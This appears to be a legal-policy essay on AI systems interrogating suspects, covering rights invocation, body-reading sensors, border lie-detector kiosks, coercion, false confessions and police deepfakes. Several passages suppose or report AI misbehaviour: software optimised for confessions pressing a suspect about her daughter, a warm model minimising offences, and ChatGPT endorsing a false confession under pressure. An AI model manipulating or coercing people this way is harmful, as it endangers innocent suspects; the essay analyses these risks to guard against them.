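The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robert L. Davis v. United States* (1994). Davis was a sailor whom naval investigators suspected of beating another sailor to death. He waived his rights, and about an hour and a half into the interview he said, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." The agents told him they would stop if he wanted one and asked whether he was requesting a lawyer or just commenting. He said he did not want one. They questioned him for another hour and stopped when he said, "I think I want a lawyer before I say anything else."

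The Court held that the first remark was not a request for a lawyer. A suspect must speak clearly enough for a reasonable officer in the circumstances to understand that he wants one. If he doesn't, the officer may continue questioning him without asking what he meant, though the majority thought asking would often be good practice. All nine justices upheld the conviction, but four, as Police Magazine notes, believed that officers should stop and clarify. *Berghuis* later applied the same requirement of clarity to the right to silence.

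The shop assistant's "maybe" almost certainly fails this test. Sotomayor's dissent lists remarks that lower courts had found too vague, and one of them, "I just don't think that I should say anything", is firmer than the shop assistant's. Another court read "I really don't want to talk about that" as a wish to avoid one subject. A detective could therefore ignore the shop assistant's remark and ask the next question.

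Before *Davis*, American courts followed three different rules. Some required all questioning to stop at any mention of a lawyer, some required a clear request, and some allowed only questions to clarify what the suspect wanted. A deployer could set an AI interviewer to follow any of these rules.

The Court's reasons for choosing the clear-request rule mostly concern human officers. If an ambiguous remark could end an interview, officers would have to make difficult judgements on the spot and would lose the confession if they guessed wrong. Software that stops at every doubtful remark doesn't have to make those judgements. The Court also reasoned that stopping would needlessly block the questioning of people willing to talk without a lawyer. That concern still applies to software, but the interruption is minor if the suspect can resume by saying that she wants to. The Court conceded that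 its rule would disadvantage people who fail to express themselves clearly because they are frightened or lack the language skills, and software that stops at every doubtful remark could prevent this.

When the shop assistant types her remark, the best setting is for the software to stop asking about the phones and ask only whether she wants to continue, stop or speak to a lawyer. Unless she clearly chooses to continue, the interview should end. The question has to be in fixed words because a language model that writes its own might ask whether she is sure she wants to lose this chance to explain, a line interrogators have long used.

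Software can miss a remark that invokes a person's rights. In 2017 the Louisiana Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Warren Demesme, who had told detectives, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". One justice wrote that the remark was too ambiguous to count as a request for a lawyer. Speech recognition that handles dialect badly could repeat that mistake across thousands of interviews. A permanent stop button would prevent some of these errors because pressing it requires no interpretation.

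Stopping must also mean ending the conversation. Once an American suspect has asked for a lawyer, the police may not question her until the lawyer is present or she reopens the conversation herself. In *Oregon v. Bradshaw* (1983), a man who had asked for a lawyer later asked an officer what was going to happen to him now. Four justices treated this as reopening the conversation, and the Court let prosecutors use what he said next. If the tablet stays on in the cell, the shop assistant may well type the same question into it later, and prosecutors could argue that she had chosen to resume. The interviewer should therefore switch off once a suspect asks for a lawyer, and any program left running for meals and medical requests should refuse to discuss the case.

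### What her body gives away

Silence protects the shop assistant only if the tablet gathers no evidence from her while she is silent. It has a camera and a microphone, and some developers have tried to infer guilt from a person's voice, gaze or pulse.

In American law, the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects testimony but not physical evidence. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), an officer smelled alcohol on the breath of a man in hospital after a car accident and arrested him, and a physician took a blood sample at the officer's direction. The U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the privilege did not apply, because the police had not forced the man to communicate anything. But the majority, in an opinion reproduced on FindLaw, added that the distinction would not always be easy to draw. It explained that lie-detector tests seem to collect physical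 evidence but may actually be meant to elicit responses that are "essentially testimonial". Judging guilt from bodily responses, "whether willed or not", would evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment, the majority wrote.

The remark was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts. Thomasen builds on it in her draft on border kiosks, which deals with this kind of interviewer. She says that if the machine asks an open question, its sensors may suggest that the answer is false but cannot supply the true one. If it offers a set of possible answers, the sensors may pick out the right one even when the person says nothing. For example, a suspect asked whether the murder weapon was a knife, a gun or a brick might react distinctly to the one she recognises. Thomasen argues that this reaction is as incriminating as saying "I recognize the weapon", and that a machine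 that obtains it without a waiver may be compelling the equivalent of a confession.

A reasonable case against her is that the privilege protects communication, and someone whose pupils widen is not trying to communicate. Police may take fingerprints and voice samples without a waiver and use both to convict. But those exist whatever the police ask, while the shop assistant's reaction to the word "locker" depends on the question and on what she knows. *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990) supports this distinction. The U.S. Supreme Court treated a drunk driver's slurred speech as physical evidence, but it treated his answer that he did not know the date of his sixth birthday as testimony. By the same reasoning, a microphone that picks up slurring collects physical evidence, but one that measures how her pitch changes when the tablet mentions the stockroom is used to find out what she knows.

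The EU directive supports a similar conclusion. It lets the authorities collect material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood or DNA. Unlike alcohol that is already in the blood before a test, a jump in the pulse does not exist until somebody asks the question.

All this assumes that the sensors work. Thomasen was fairly hopeful about them in the draft, but the abstract of the published chapter calls the improvement in methods "purported". Using working sensors on a silent suspect defeats her silence, and using faulty ones gives investigators a false reason to suspect her. Police therefore have no good reason to use them on someone who has not agreed, and agreeing to answer questions should not count as agreeing to the sensors. Thomasen would let a suspect volunteer for a scan to clear her name, but a suspect in a cell may feel that refusing would make her look guilty.

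### The border kiosks since then

Thomasen's animated border guard was AVATAR, a kiosk that University of Arizona researchers developed with money from the Department of Homeland Security. Its cameras and microphone recorded travellers' eyes, voice and posture as they answered, and the software decided who needed further screening. She saw a particular danger in making every traveller use one. Travellers can refuse to answer a border officer and accept consequences such as delay or suspicion, but they cannot control how their pupils move. Some people, such as refugees escaping a repressive state, also have good reason to deceive a guard. The published chapter adds that the animated face makes the kiosk look like a mechanical border officer and so hides how much data it collects.

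Researchers tested AVATAR at the Arizona border with Mexico and at Bucharest airport in the early 2010s, but no border agency is known to have adopted it for routine use. Its European counterpart, iBorderCtrl, did no better. Its lie detector was right roughly three times in four in an early laboratory test on about 30 volunteers. When a reporter from The Intercept answered all 16 of its questions honestly in 2019, the system classed four answers as lies.

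Even at the accuracy measured in the laboratory, the system would make a border unworkable. Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through, 100 of them lying, and the machine is right three times in four about both groups. It catches 75 liars and flags about 25,000 honest people, or more than 300 for every liar it catches. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents but won only partial access, and the EU's highest court rejected his appeal in 2023. The EU's AI Act classes lie detectors for police and border authorities as high-risk, which allows them under conditions.

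### Whether the limit should carry over unchanged

The core of the right should apply to software exactly as it does to detectives: a warning before questioning in custody, no compelled answers, and a stop when the suspect asks for one. The American rules on waiver and invocation should be stricter for software. They tolerate ambiguity largely because officers have to make quick judgements under pressure, whereas software can easily pause. Software can also keep asking questions for longer than any detective, which makes it more dangerous to treat one tired answer as a waiver. English law should instead stop juries from holding a defendant's silence against them when software asked the questions. Every jurisdiction should require a separate waiver for sensors that read the body.

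American judges would be free to make this change. The majority in *Davis* described the ban on further questioning as a safeguard that the Court had devised and the Constitution does not require, so the Court could adapt it to a new kind of questioner. The Court has been reluctant to extend these safeguards, however, so stricter rules are more likely to come from legislatures or from police forces' own policies. A force's policy offers suspects less protection, because a confession that police obtain in breach of it may still be admissible.

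A stricter rule for software could also backfire. If the shop assistant can stop the tablet with a "maybe" but must make an unambiguous request to stop a detective, a police force that wants confessions will send in the detective. That is a reason to raise the standard for detectives too. The software would make it harder to argue that the higher standard is impractical, because if an AI interviewer can pause and ask the shop assistant what she meant by "maybe", so can a detective.

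## Coercion: whether software can force a confession

Suppose the shop assistant has understood her rights and agreed to answer the tablet's questions. Before prosecutors can use her confession in an American court, it must also pass the voluntariness test. According to Healy's *Designed Deceit* (2024), a confession is generally voluntary if the police did not induce it by duress, fear or compulsion. The prosecution has to prove that the confession was voluntary, but only on the balance of probabilities. If the pressure comes from a program, a court has to decide whether it counts as coercion.

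### The voluntariness test

In *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions of three Black men whom officers had beaten until they confessed. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a scientific review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), explains that American police then moved towards psychological methods and that judges now weigh all the circumstances of a confession. These include force, threats, promises, long detention, isolation, and denial of food or sleep. Judges also consider the suspect's age, intelligence, and physical and mental health.

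In *Lynumn v. Illinois* (1963), officers told a mother that she would lose her children and their state aid unless she cooperated, and the Supreme Court held her confession involuntary. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), a detective questioned a badly wounded man in intensive care for hours, although the man repeatedly asked him to stop. Mincey had a tube in his mouth and wrote his answers on paper. The Court held his statements involuntary too.

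Software could repeat both mistakes. A model that has read the shop assistant's file and tells her that cooperating would be best for her children comes close to making the threat in *Lynumn*. A program that receives only typed text may not detect that she is feverish, drunk or in withdrawal, though a detective in the room would. Someone has to check that she is fit to be interviewed, both before and during the questioning.

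The test protects suspects less than the list of factors suggests. Kassin and colleagues report that American judges seldom find a confession involuntary when the pressure was psychological. If a trial judge wrongly admits a forced confession, an appeal court may still uphold the conviction by ruling that the mistake made no difference to the verdict.

### Thirty-six hours in Memphis

In 1941 police in Memphis, Tennessee, suspected E. E. Ashcraft of hiring a man to kill his wife. They took him to the county jail on a Saturday evening, sat him under a bright light and questioned him until Monday morning, about 36 hours later, with almost no rest. The officers testified that they worked in relays because they were too tired to continue without a break. They said he eventually confessed, which he denied. In *Ashcraft v. Tennessee* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this questioning was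 "inherently coercive", without having to examine how well Ashcraft in particular had withstood it.

Justice Jackson objected in dissent that if the length of questioning decides whether a confession was coerced, the Court should say where the limit lies, and he asked about 24 hours, 12, 6 and 1. The Court has never given a number. This has mattered less with human detectives than it might have, because questioning someone through the night takes several officers and a lot of overtime. Software on one tablet could question a suspect from Saturday to Monday, and might take up little of the officers' time.

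Research gives good reason to worry about long sessions. In a survey that Kassin and colleagues cite, 631 North American investigators estimated that a typical interrogation lasts about 1.6 hours. The legal scholars Steven Drizin and Richard Leo analysed 125 proven false confessions, and in the 47 cases where records of the length survived, interrogations averaged 16.3 hours, including breaks. Some of the difference may arise because innocent people keep denying the crime, so the police keep questioning them. But experiments suggest that fatigue is also a cause. In one, people who had stayed awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession the next morning than people who had slept, and the odds of signing were 4.5 times higher among those who felt very sleepy.

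England and Wales set the kind of numerical limits on questioning and detention that Jackson asked for. Code C, the PACE code on detention, entitles a detainee to at least eight continuous hours of rest in any 24, normally at night and free from questioning. Interviews should pause for at least 15 minutes about every two hours, and usually for at least 45 minutes at mealtimes. The police can normally hold someone for 24 hours without charge. For more serious offences, a senior officer can extend this to 36 hours, and magistrates can extend it to 96.

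These breaks are for the suspect, so they still make sense when the questioner needs no rest. But Code C lets the interviewer delay a break for reasons such as a risk of harm to someone or of prejudice to the investigation. An AI interviewer should not have that discretion. The program should lock when a break is due, and only a named officer should be able to unlock it, with reasons on the record. Kassin and colleagues propose a similar rule for detectives, with internal time limits that only a supervisor can extend.

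### Pressure that nobody ordered

In August 1983 Francis Connelly walked up to a police officer in Denver and said he had murdered someone and wanted to talk about it. The officer warned him of his rights, and Connelly then described the killing. The next day he said voices had sent him. A psychiatrist concluded that he had schizophrenia and believed God had told him either to confess or to kill himself.

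The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986) that Francis Connelly's confession was voluntary in the constitutional sense. A confession is involuntary only if coercive police activity helped produce it. The officers had done nothing wrong, so excluding the confession would not have deterred any misconduct. The Court left the confession's reliability to the ordinary rules of evidence.

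Now suppose that the police instruct the tablet only to get a full account from the shop assistant. Her answers get longer whenever her daughter comes up, so the software keeps returning to that subject until she confesses. No officer planned this or knew about it. Prosecutors could argue that, as in *Connelly*, the police did nothing coercive.

The argument is weaker than it looks because the voices Connelly heard had nothing to do with the police, whereas the police own the tablet, chose its instructions and locked the shop assistant in a room with it. An older case, *Townsend v. Sain* (1963), supports the shop assistant. A police doctor had given a heroin addict a drug that can act as a truth serum, and the man confessed. The Court said it did not matter whether the people who gave him the drug and questioned him knew it could have this effect. An officer who switches on a model without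 knowing that it presses people about their children is in much the same position.

*Connelly* makes that precedent less secure, because the majority described *Townsend* as a case of police wrongdoing and stressed that the officers knew the suspect had received drugs. No American court appears to have decided which reading applies to software. The better answer is that questioning a suspect in custody is police conduct whatever device the police use, and that a judge should assess the pressure from the messages themselves. As with the *Innis* definition, a rule that depended on what the officers knew would reward them for knowing less.

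A deployer that keeps whichever version of the software gets the most confessions is selecting for software that pressures people, even if nobody intends this or instructs the software to do it.

If the shop's own chatbot presses her instead, the due-process test does not protect her unless the shop was acting for the police. The *Connelly* majority wrote that even outrageous conduct by a private party does not make evidence inadmissible under the Due Process Clause.

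*Confession and Confrontation*, an article in the California Law Review, proposes a test that would avoid the question of police fault. It argues that the voluntariness rule has little to do with whether a confession is reliable, and that the Sixth Amendment should fill the gap. That amendment entitles defendants to confront the witnesses against them, and a defendant who confesses to the police becomes, in effect, a witness against himself. Courts in 1791 refused confessions that came from hope or fear, so the article proposes that prosecutors should not be able to use such a confession unless the defendant testifies. The test would suit software well, because a suspect can feel hope or fear whoever or whatever causes it. But it is not the law, and several courts have rejected one of its premises, that a defendant's confession counts as hearsay.

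### Oppression and unreliability in England and Wales

English law does not have the same gap. Under section 76 of PACE, once the defence raises the point, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the confession was not obtained by oppression or as a result of anything "said or done" that was likely, in the circumstances, to make a confession unreliable. Oppression includes torture, inhuman or degrading treatment, and violence or the threat of it. If the prosecution fails, the judge must exclude the confession even if it is true.

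The Court of Appeal held in *R v Fulling* (1987) that oppression means the burdensome, harsh or wrongful use of authority, and thought it would almost always involve some impropriety by the questioner. Stephen Miller's case shows that questioning can be oppressive without violence. Police in Cardiff interviewed him for about 13 hours over five days in 1988 about the murder of Lynette White. He denied involvement more than 300 times before he confessed. The Court of Appeal heard the tapes and quashed his conviction in 1992. Another man later admitted the murder.

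A program could put the same accusation to someone 300 times in the same calm tone. It is uncertain whether a judge would call that oppression, since the word suggests a person who abuses power. But the second part of section 76 does not require anyone to be at fault. The court asks whether anything said or done was likely, in the circumstances, to make a confession unreliable. A tablet's messages are plainly something said or done, and they come from outside the suspect, as the Court of Appeal requires. Voices like those Connelly heard probably would not meet that requirement.

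Section 76 also covers confessions to private investigators, as *Dhorajiwala* showed, so it would protect the shop assistant if the shop's chatbot wore her down. The prosecution would have to show that the software's questioning was unlikely to make a confession unreliable. That may be hard if the vendor won't disclose how the model behaves or the deployer never tested it. Section 76 sets the right rule for software, and American legislatures could enact it.

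### How innocent people come to confess

False confessions are common in wrongful convictions, though most people find it hard to believe that they would confess to a crime they had not committed. False confessions played a part in nearly 30% of the American cases in which DNA evidence later cleared the convicted person, according to Kassin and colleagues. In a newer European register of 136 exonerations, the figure is 37%.

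The review distinguishes three kinds of false confession. Some people confess without pressure, for example to protect a relative. Others know they are innocent but give in to end the interrogation or to gain something, such as sleep or a phone call. Still others come to believe they did it. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother dead. After hours of questioning and a supposedly failed polygraph, he told the police that it really looked as if he had done it.

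Long custody in isolation, false evidence, excuses that imply leniency, and innocence itself all make false confessions more likely. Young people, suggestible people, and people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness are at greater risk. In 24 of 34 British wrongful convictions that rested mainly on a confession, the suspect's mental vulnerability was the main factor.

Innocence puts suspects at risk because they expect the truth to protect them. In a mock-theft experiment, 81% of innocent participants waived their Miranda rights, compared with 36% of guilty ones, and most of the innocent said they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder he did not commit, later said he had told the police what they wanted to hear and thought it would be all right in the end. Innocent people may therefore be more likely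 than guilty ones to keep talking to an AI interviewer.

In the best-known laboratory experiment, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996) accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, which none of them had pressed, and asked them to sign a confession. On the accusation alone, 48% signed. When someone working for the researchers claimed to have seen it happen, 94% did. The stakes were low, and a student who is unsure which key she touched is in a different position from a murder suspect. But the students who signed on the accusation alone had heard no false evidence, and software can accuse someone as easily as a detective can.

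The greater danger with a language model may be that it offers suspects excuses. Interrogators call this tactic minimisation. The detective suggests that anyone might have done the same, and the suspect infers that the punishment will be light, although nobody has promised that. Melissa Russano and colleagues tested it in 2005 by accusing students of cheating on a problem they were supposed to solve alone. Of the innocent students, 6% confessed when questioned without special tactics, 18% with minimisation, and 43% with both minimisation and an offer of leniency.

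Developers train chatbots to be warm and understanding, so a model could easily tell the shop assistant that people on low pay are under terrible strain and that nobody would blame her. These remarks minimise the offence, though the vendor might regard them as good manners. Later research cited by Kassin and colleagues found minimisation particularly effective at producing confessions once the questioner had built a rapport. A deployer should therefore forbid the software to offer any excuse for the offence or comment on its seriousness.

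Critics object that most of these experiments use students accused of trivial things, whereas real suspects face prison and have a strong reason not to confess. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact percentages, but the same risk factors appear in real exonerations. In pooled experiments, accusatory interviews cut the odds of a true confession by almost half and raised the odds of a false one nearly fourfold, compared with information-gathering interviews.

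### Whether machines can exert this kind of pressure

No published experiment appears to have tested whether innocent people confess when a language model interrogates them. The closest large body of evidence concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations, most of them between a participant and a human or AI persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something neutral.

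The AI systems shifted opinion more than every group of human persuaders. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who shifted opinion by 8.3 points, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

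A model's skill at changing opinions about housing policy is only indirect evidence that it could make an innocent person confess to theft. The study's participants had volunteered, could leave at any time and lost at most a pound. People can change a political opinion without any awkwardness, but the shop assistant knows whether she took the phones, and she could lose her job and her liberty by admitting it. Interrogation also depends on fear, isolation and exhaustion, none of which the study tested.

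Two of the findings still bear on interrogation. The first is that the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. An interrogator who recites the case against a suspect also piles up claims. A deployer should therefore cap the length and speed of the software's messages as well as the hours of questioning, because a fast model can make far more accusations in an hour than a detective can.

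The effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about politics, but a confession harms the suspect as soon as she signs it, even if she soon changes her mind.

Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, reversed the roles in 2026 by interrogating ChatGPT. The Intercept reported that he accused it of hacking his email and sending messages to his contacts, which it could not have done. ChatGPT did not confess when he told it that things would go better if it did. Heaton then claimed that a real employee of OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had told him of a flaw in the code that made the hacking possible, and he offered to draft a statement. ChatGPT eventually endorsed one saying that OpenAI's investigation had reached this conclusion and that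 ChatGPT accepted it.

Kassin responded that if a chatbot can confess falsely without being stressed, tired or short of sleep, nobody is safe, but that doesn't follow. The shop assistant can remember Friday night, whereas ChatGPT had no record of the supposed hacking to check the story against. It also faced no punishment, and developers train chatbots to go along with users. Its confession was closer to accepting a report than to admitting an act. The exercise was also informal and done only once, with no comparison.

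The exercise is more useful as a warning about AI as the questioner. A model that accepts an invented finding from its user may also accept an officer's assurance that the suspect is guilty, and question her on that assumption. Heaton also guessed that a program trained by questioning itself, solely to produce as many confessions as possible, would end up with something like the Reid method, though nobody has reported trying this.

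### A ban on machine torture and the hope of a fairer interviewer

*Stranger Than Science Fiction* (McAllister, 2017), a Minnesota Law Review note, proposes the most far-reaching legal response so far, a protocol to the UN Convention against Torture. The 1984 treaty defines torture as severe pain or suffering intentionally inflicted for purposes such as getting a confession, with an official's involvement. The United States ratified it on the understanding that torture requires specific intent. Government lawyers later used this to argue that interrogators who knew they were causing severe pain were not torturing anyone unless causing it was their precise objective.

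McAllister fears that autonomous machines will make this kind of evasion easier. A robot that inflicts suffering has no intention in the legal sense, and its operators can say it malfunctioned. Her protocol would prohibit torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment through autonomous devices and hold the humans behind them liable. It would define torture by conduct rather than intent, cover the use of a robot's mere presence as a threat, and require states to review the text as the technology changes. It would not ban questioning by AI as such.

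Her concern has some precedent. In 1983 the CIA tested a simple program called Analiza on an alleged agent. The program stored the topics he had covered and probed for his weak points. In its own account, the agency noted that he could switch the program off, which a real detainee abroad could not do.

The gap she describes is probably narrower than she suggests. As she notes, international judges have convicted commanders who gave orders knowing that a crime was substantially likely to follow, and that reasoning could apply to an official who left a detainee with a machine he knew to be cruel. A conduct-based rule would make a difference in the harder case, where nobody knew. It would also matter in criminal trials, because the Convention bars courts from using statements that result from torture as evidence against the person who made them. But a treaty on torture sets too high a threshold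 for ordinary police work. The messages that wear the shop assistant down could produce a false confession without ever amounting to cruel treatment.

Others hope that software could question people more fairly than officers do. They argue that it has no temper or prejudice of its own to act on, so it could reduce false confessions and the racial disparities among the people who make them. This argument has some merit, because officers who presume guilt tend to question more aggressively, and the suspects then sound defensive, which seems to confirm the suspicion. A detective cannot forget that his colleagues think the shop assistant did it, but a deployer can leave that belief out of what the software receives, let it collect her account first, and have a human handle any later challenge.

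But the racial argument is overstated. Black people make up 13.6% of the American population and 53% of the first 3,200 people in the national register of exonerations. Kassin and colleagues found little or no research on whether Black suspects are at greater risk of confessing falsely once questioning begins. There is stronger evidence that police are more likely to suspect Black people, and courteous questioning by software does not change whom police detain. Language models also learn from human writing and can pick up its prejudices.

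The claim that software would draw fewer false confessions is easy to test. Before a police force uses an AI interviewer on suspects, it could repeat the cheating experiment with the software questioning volunteers known to be innocent. If they confess to the software more often than to trained human interviewers, the police should not use it in custody.

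## Lying to suspects about the evidence

An AI interviewer could put heavy pressure on the shop assistant without threatening her or keeping her awake, by telling her that a camera in the stockroom filmed her taking the phones when there is no camera. In most of the United States, a detective may tell an adult suspect this kind of lie, and judges usually admit the confession that follows. English and German law are stricter, and some American states now restrict police lies to children.

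### What American police may say

The American rule comes from *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969). Police falsely told a murder suspect that his companion had implicated him, and the suspect confessed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the lie was relevant to whether the confession was voluntary but was not enough to make it inadmissible.

Lower courts have since gone much further. Logan's *Deepfakes in Interrogations* (2025) collects cases in which officers falsely claimed to have fingerprints from a victim's home, a failed polygraph, surveillance video, or satellite images of a suspect's car at the scene. Judges have called some of these lies reprehensible or deplorable but still admitted the confessions. In a study that Logan cites, most of the recent offenders wrongly believed that the law stops officers from lying about an eyewitness.

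### Forged laboratory reports

In 1988 police in Florida suspected Paul Cayward, who was 19, of sexually assaulting and smothering his five-year-old niece, but thought they had too little evidence to charge him. With the knowledge of the state attorney's office, they forged two laboratory reports, one on a state agency's stationery and one on a testing company's. Both reports linked semen on the girl's underwear to him. Cayward denied everything until officers showed him the reports. Later he asked what would happen next, and an investigator told him the case was going to a grand jury and the state would seek the death penalty. He then admitted his involvement.

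In *State v. Cayward* (1989), three judges of the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that excluded a confession obtained with two forged laboratory reports. They admitted that they could hardly separate spoken lies from forged documents "purely on legal grounds", given the spoken lies that courts had already tolerated, but they gave several practical reasons for doing so. An official-looking report seems more permanent and reliable than a remark. Suspects expect officers to make claims to test their reactions, but not to manufacture evidence. A forged report can also outlast the interrogation. A clerk may file it, a newspaper may obtain it under public records law, or a prosecutor who never met the officers may put it before a jury. The judges noted that Florida courts might accept one of the two reports without further proof that it was genuine. They also feared that officers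 who could forge a laboratory report might go on to forge warrants and judgments.

The facts support the worry that forged reports will end up in official files better than the worry that they are especially persuasive. Cayward confessed after hearing about the death penalty, so nobody can tell how much the reports contributed. Other courts have doubted that forging a document is much different from lying aloud. Nevada's highest court called the difference between a false spoken claim and a forged report "a distinction without a real difference", and a Virginia court admitted a confession that police had obtained with fake fingerprint and hair reports.

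Experiments suggest that seeing false evidence affects people more than hearing about it. In one that Logan describes, 60 students did a gambling task on a computer, and researchers then showed some of them a doctored video of another student cheating. Nearly half of those who saw the video were willing to testify that they had witnessed the cheating themselves, compared with one in ten of those who only heard about it. In another experiment, almost everyone who saw a fake video of their own supposed misconduct confessed to it, and they did so sooner than people who were only told that a video existed. The percentages for students may not hold for murder suspects, but pictures seem to add to the pressure.

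### Photographs, videos and voices made by AI

AI makes it easy to forge evidence, including kinds the police could never fake well. Healy imagines officers who alter the recorded interview of one murder suspect, lip movements included, so that he appears to say his partner planned the killing and pulled the trigger. In a second scenario, they turn a boy's words about how much his father loves his mother into an account of his father hitting her. In a third, they show a man who was too drunk to remember the evening a fake video of himself cutting the victim's throat in a bar. When Brickey wrote in early 2026, there were no public reports of police using AI to deceive suspects.

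In *State v. Patton* (2003), an officer posed on tape as an eyewitness to a killing, and the recording included true details of the defendant's past misconduct to make it convincing. The defendant confessed after hearing it, but a New Jersey appeal court threw out the confession and barred police from using physical evidence they had fabricated, comparing the practice to physical coercion. That rule would plainly cover an AI copy of a real neighbour's voice.

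The Florida judges' reasons apply more strongly to AI fakes than to paper ones. Suspects would struggle to spot an AI fake. In studies that Healy cites, viewers correctly identified one fake video 77.6% of the time but another only 46.7% of the time. Listeners caught fake voices 73% of the time, and training made no difference. These studies date from 2021 and 2023, and fakes have improved since. A video also spreads more easily than a photocopied report. Police could add a hidden label identifying the file as fake, to reduce the risk that someone later mistakes it for evidence. The label would not help the suspect, because the deception works only if she believes the fake is real.

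The tablet's own messages are harder to classify. If it types that a colleague saw the shop assistant take the phones, the lie is in writing, but it is not a forged witness statement. She can reread it, and it stays in the transcript. A court that follows *Cayward* could reasonably treat the message as speech when judging its effect on her and as a document when judging the risk of false evidence in the case file. The case for excluding the confession becomes much stronger if the software displays a statement with the colleague's name and signature.

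### What spoken lies can do

The Thomas Perez case shows how much harm officers can do without forging anything. Police in Fontana, California, had found tiny bloodstains in the house he shared with his missing father, and they thought they smelled a dead body. According to Brickey, they drove Perez around the city asking where he had dumped the corpse. They told him his father was in the morgue with stab wounds, and that Perez had killed him but could not remember it. They brought in his dog and told him to say goodbye, claiming it had to be put down because watching the murder had traumatised it. Perez tore out his hair, hit himself and confessed. When the officers left the room, he tried to hang himself with a shoelace.

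The bloodstains came from Perez's father's diabetes tests. Perez's sister told the police that their father was visiting her, but nobody told Perez for almost three days, while he was on a psychiatric hold. Prosecutors never charged him, and he later won money from the city in a civil suit.

In 1988, 17-year-old Martin Tankleff found his mother dead and his father unconscious at their home on Long Island. A detective pretended to take a phone call from the hospital, then told Tankleff that his father had woken up and accused him. His father never woke up. Healy recounts how Tankleff began to wonder aloud whether he could have blacked out and done it, and then described the killings. The courts upheld his conviction, and he was not cleared until 2008.

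Both men would have lost under a rule that banned only forged documents and deepfakes. The lies worked because each came from someone in authority and was about something the suspect could not check from inside the room. A tablet that tells the shop assistant about a camera has the same advantages.

### The case for letting police lie

Police can argue that in cases like Cayward's, where a child is dead and there is too little evidence to charge the only suspect, a lie may be the last chance of learning what happened. The 2001 edition of the Reid method's manual described trickery as often indispensable for getting the truth from guilty people. According to the current edition, false evidence alone would not make an innocent person confess, because she knows she did not do it. Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor, argues that made-up evidence puts no more pressure on a suspect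 than real evidence would, and probably less, since suspects can often detect the trick.

Perez and Tankleff are strong counterexamples to the manual's claim. Logan points out that AI fakes weaken Slobogin's claim, because people are bad at recognising them. An innocent suspect may also confess without believing the video herself, if she thinks a jury will believe it. If the shop assistant sees herself on film carrying phones out of the stockroom, she may decide that her denials are useless and that admitting a small theft is the safest course. The better the fake, the more sensible that looks. The manual concedes that an innocent person might plausibly confess if the investigator used false evidence to persuade him that he would go to prison whatever he said, and offered leniency in return for a confession.

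The benefit to the police is also smaller than the argument assumes. When Richard Leo watched American interrogations in the 1990s, detectives confronted suspects with false evidence in 30% of them. They succeeded in 83% of those cases, compared with 78% of those in which they used true evidence. Differences between the cases could easily explain a gap that small, and the figures do not show how many of the extra confessions were true. The pooled experiments on information-gathering interviews, which produced more true confessions and fewer false ones, suggest that police do not need to lie in most cases. Some guilty people will probably escape conviction if police stop lying.

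A ban on false evidence would also not cover bluffing, in which a detective mentions evidence that nobody has examined yet, such as camera footage, without claiming that it shows anything. Research that Logan cites suggests that bluffing is particularly effective at getting innocent people to confess, because they expect the evidence to clear them later and want the interrogation to end now.

### Logan's case for banning deepfakes

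Logan argues for a flat ban on police deepfakes in interrogations, though he is sympathetic to banning all lies about evidence. He cites the effect on suspects and the danger of fakes ending up in other files, and he wants police and judges to have a clear rule in place of the vague voluntariness test. He also worries that if the public learns that police make fake videos, jurors may doubt real ones, and guilty defendants will find it easier to claim that genuine footage is fake.

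The legal system has also changed since *Frazier*. Well over 90% of American convictions now come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can threaten defendants who go to trial with much longer sentences. A confession can therefore settle a case before anyone examines how the police obtained it. The Constitution may not require prosecutors to reveal a deepfake before a plea. Even if the defence suspects one, expert analysis typically costs $5,000 to $15,000, which few defendants can afford.

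Logan thinks smaller changes would not work. Judges could give a deepfake extra weight in the voluntariness test, but it would still be one factor among many. A higher burden of proof would achieve little while judges regard the lie as lawful. In 2016, Kentucky's Supreme Court told judges to presume that a confession obtained with a forged document is unconstitutional until prosecutors show otherwise. Logan finds this rule less objectionable but still too uncertain to guide an officer in advance. Later stages of a case offer little protection. Judges who accept guilty pleas ask few questions about the facts, and many defendants who plead guilty also give up the right to appeal. Mock jurors recognise false evidence as coercive but still give weight to the confessions it produces.

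Logan's argument explains why courts need a firm rule, but not why the rule should cover only deepfakes. Most of the research he relies on concerns false evidence in general, and the pressure to plead guilty is just as great after a spoken lie. The best reasons for singling out deepfakes are that they can contaminate case files and that a narrow ban has a better chance of becoming law, since bills that limit police powers usually face strong opposition. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a police force that breaks it is unlikely to admit it. Logan would therefore require disclosure, as some laws already do for facial recognition.

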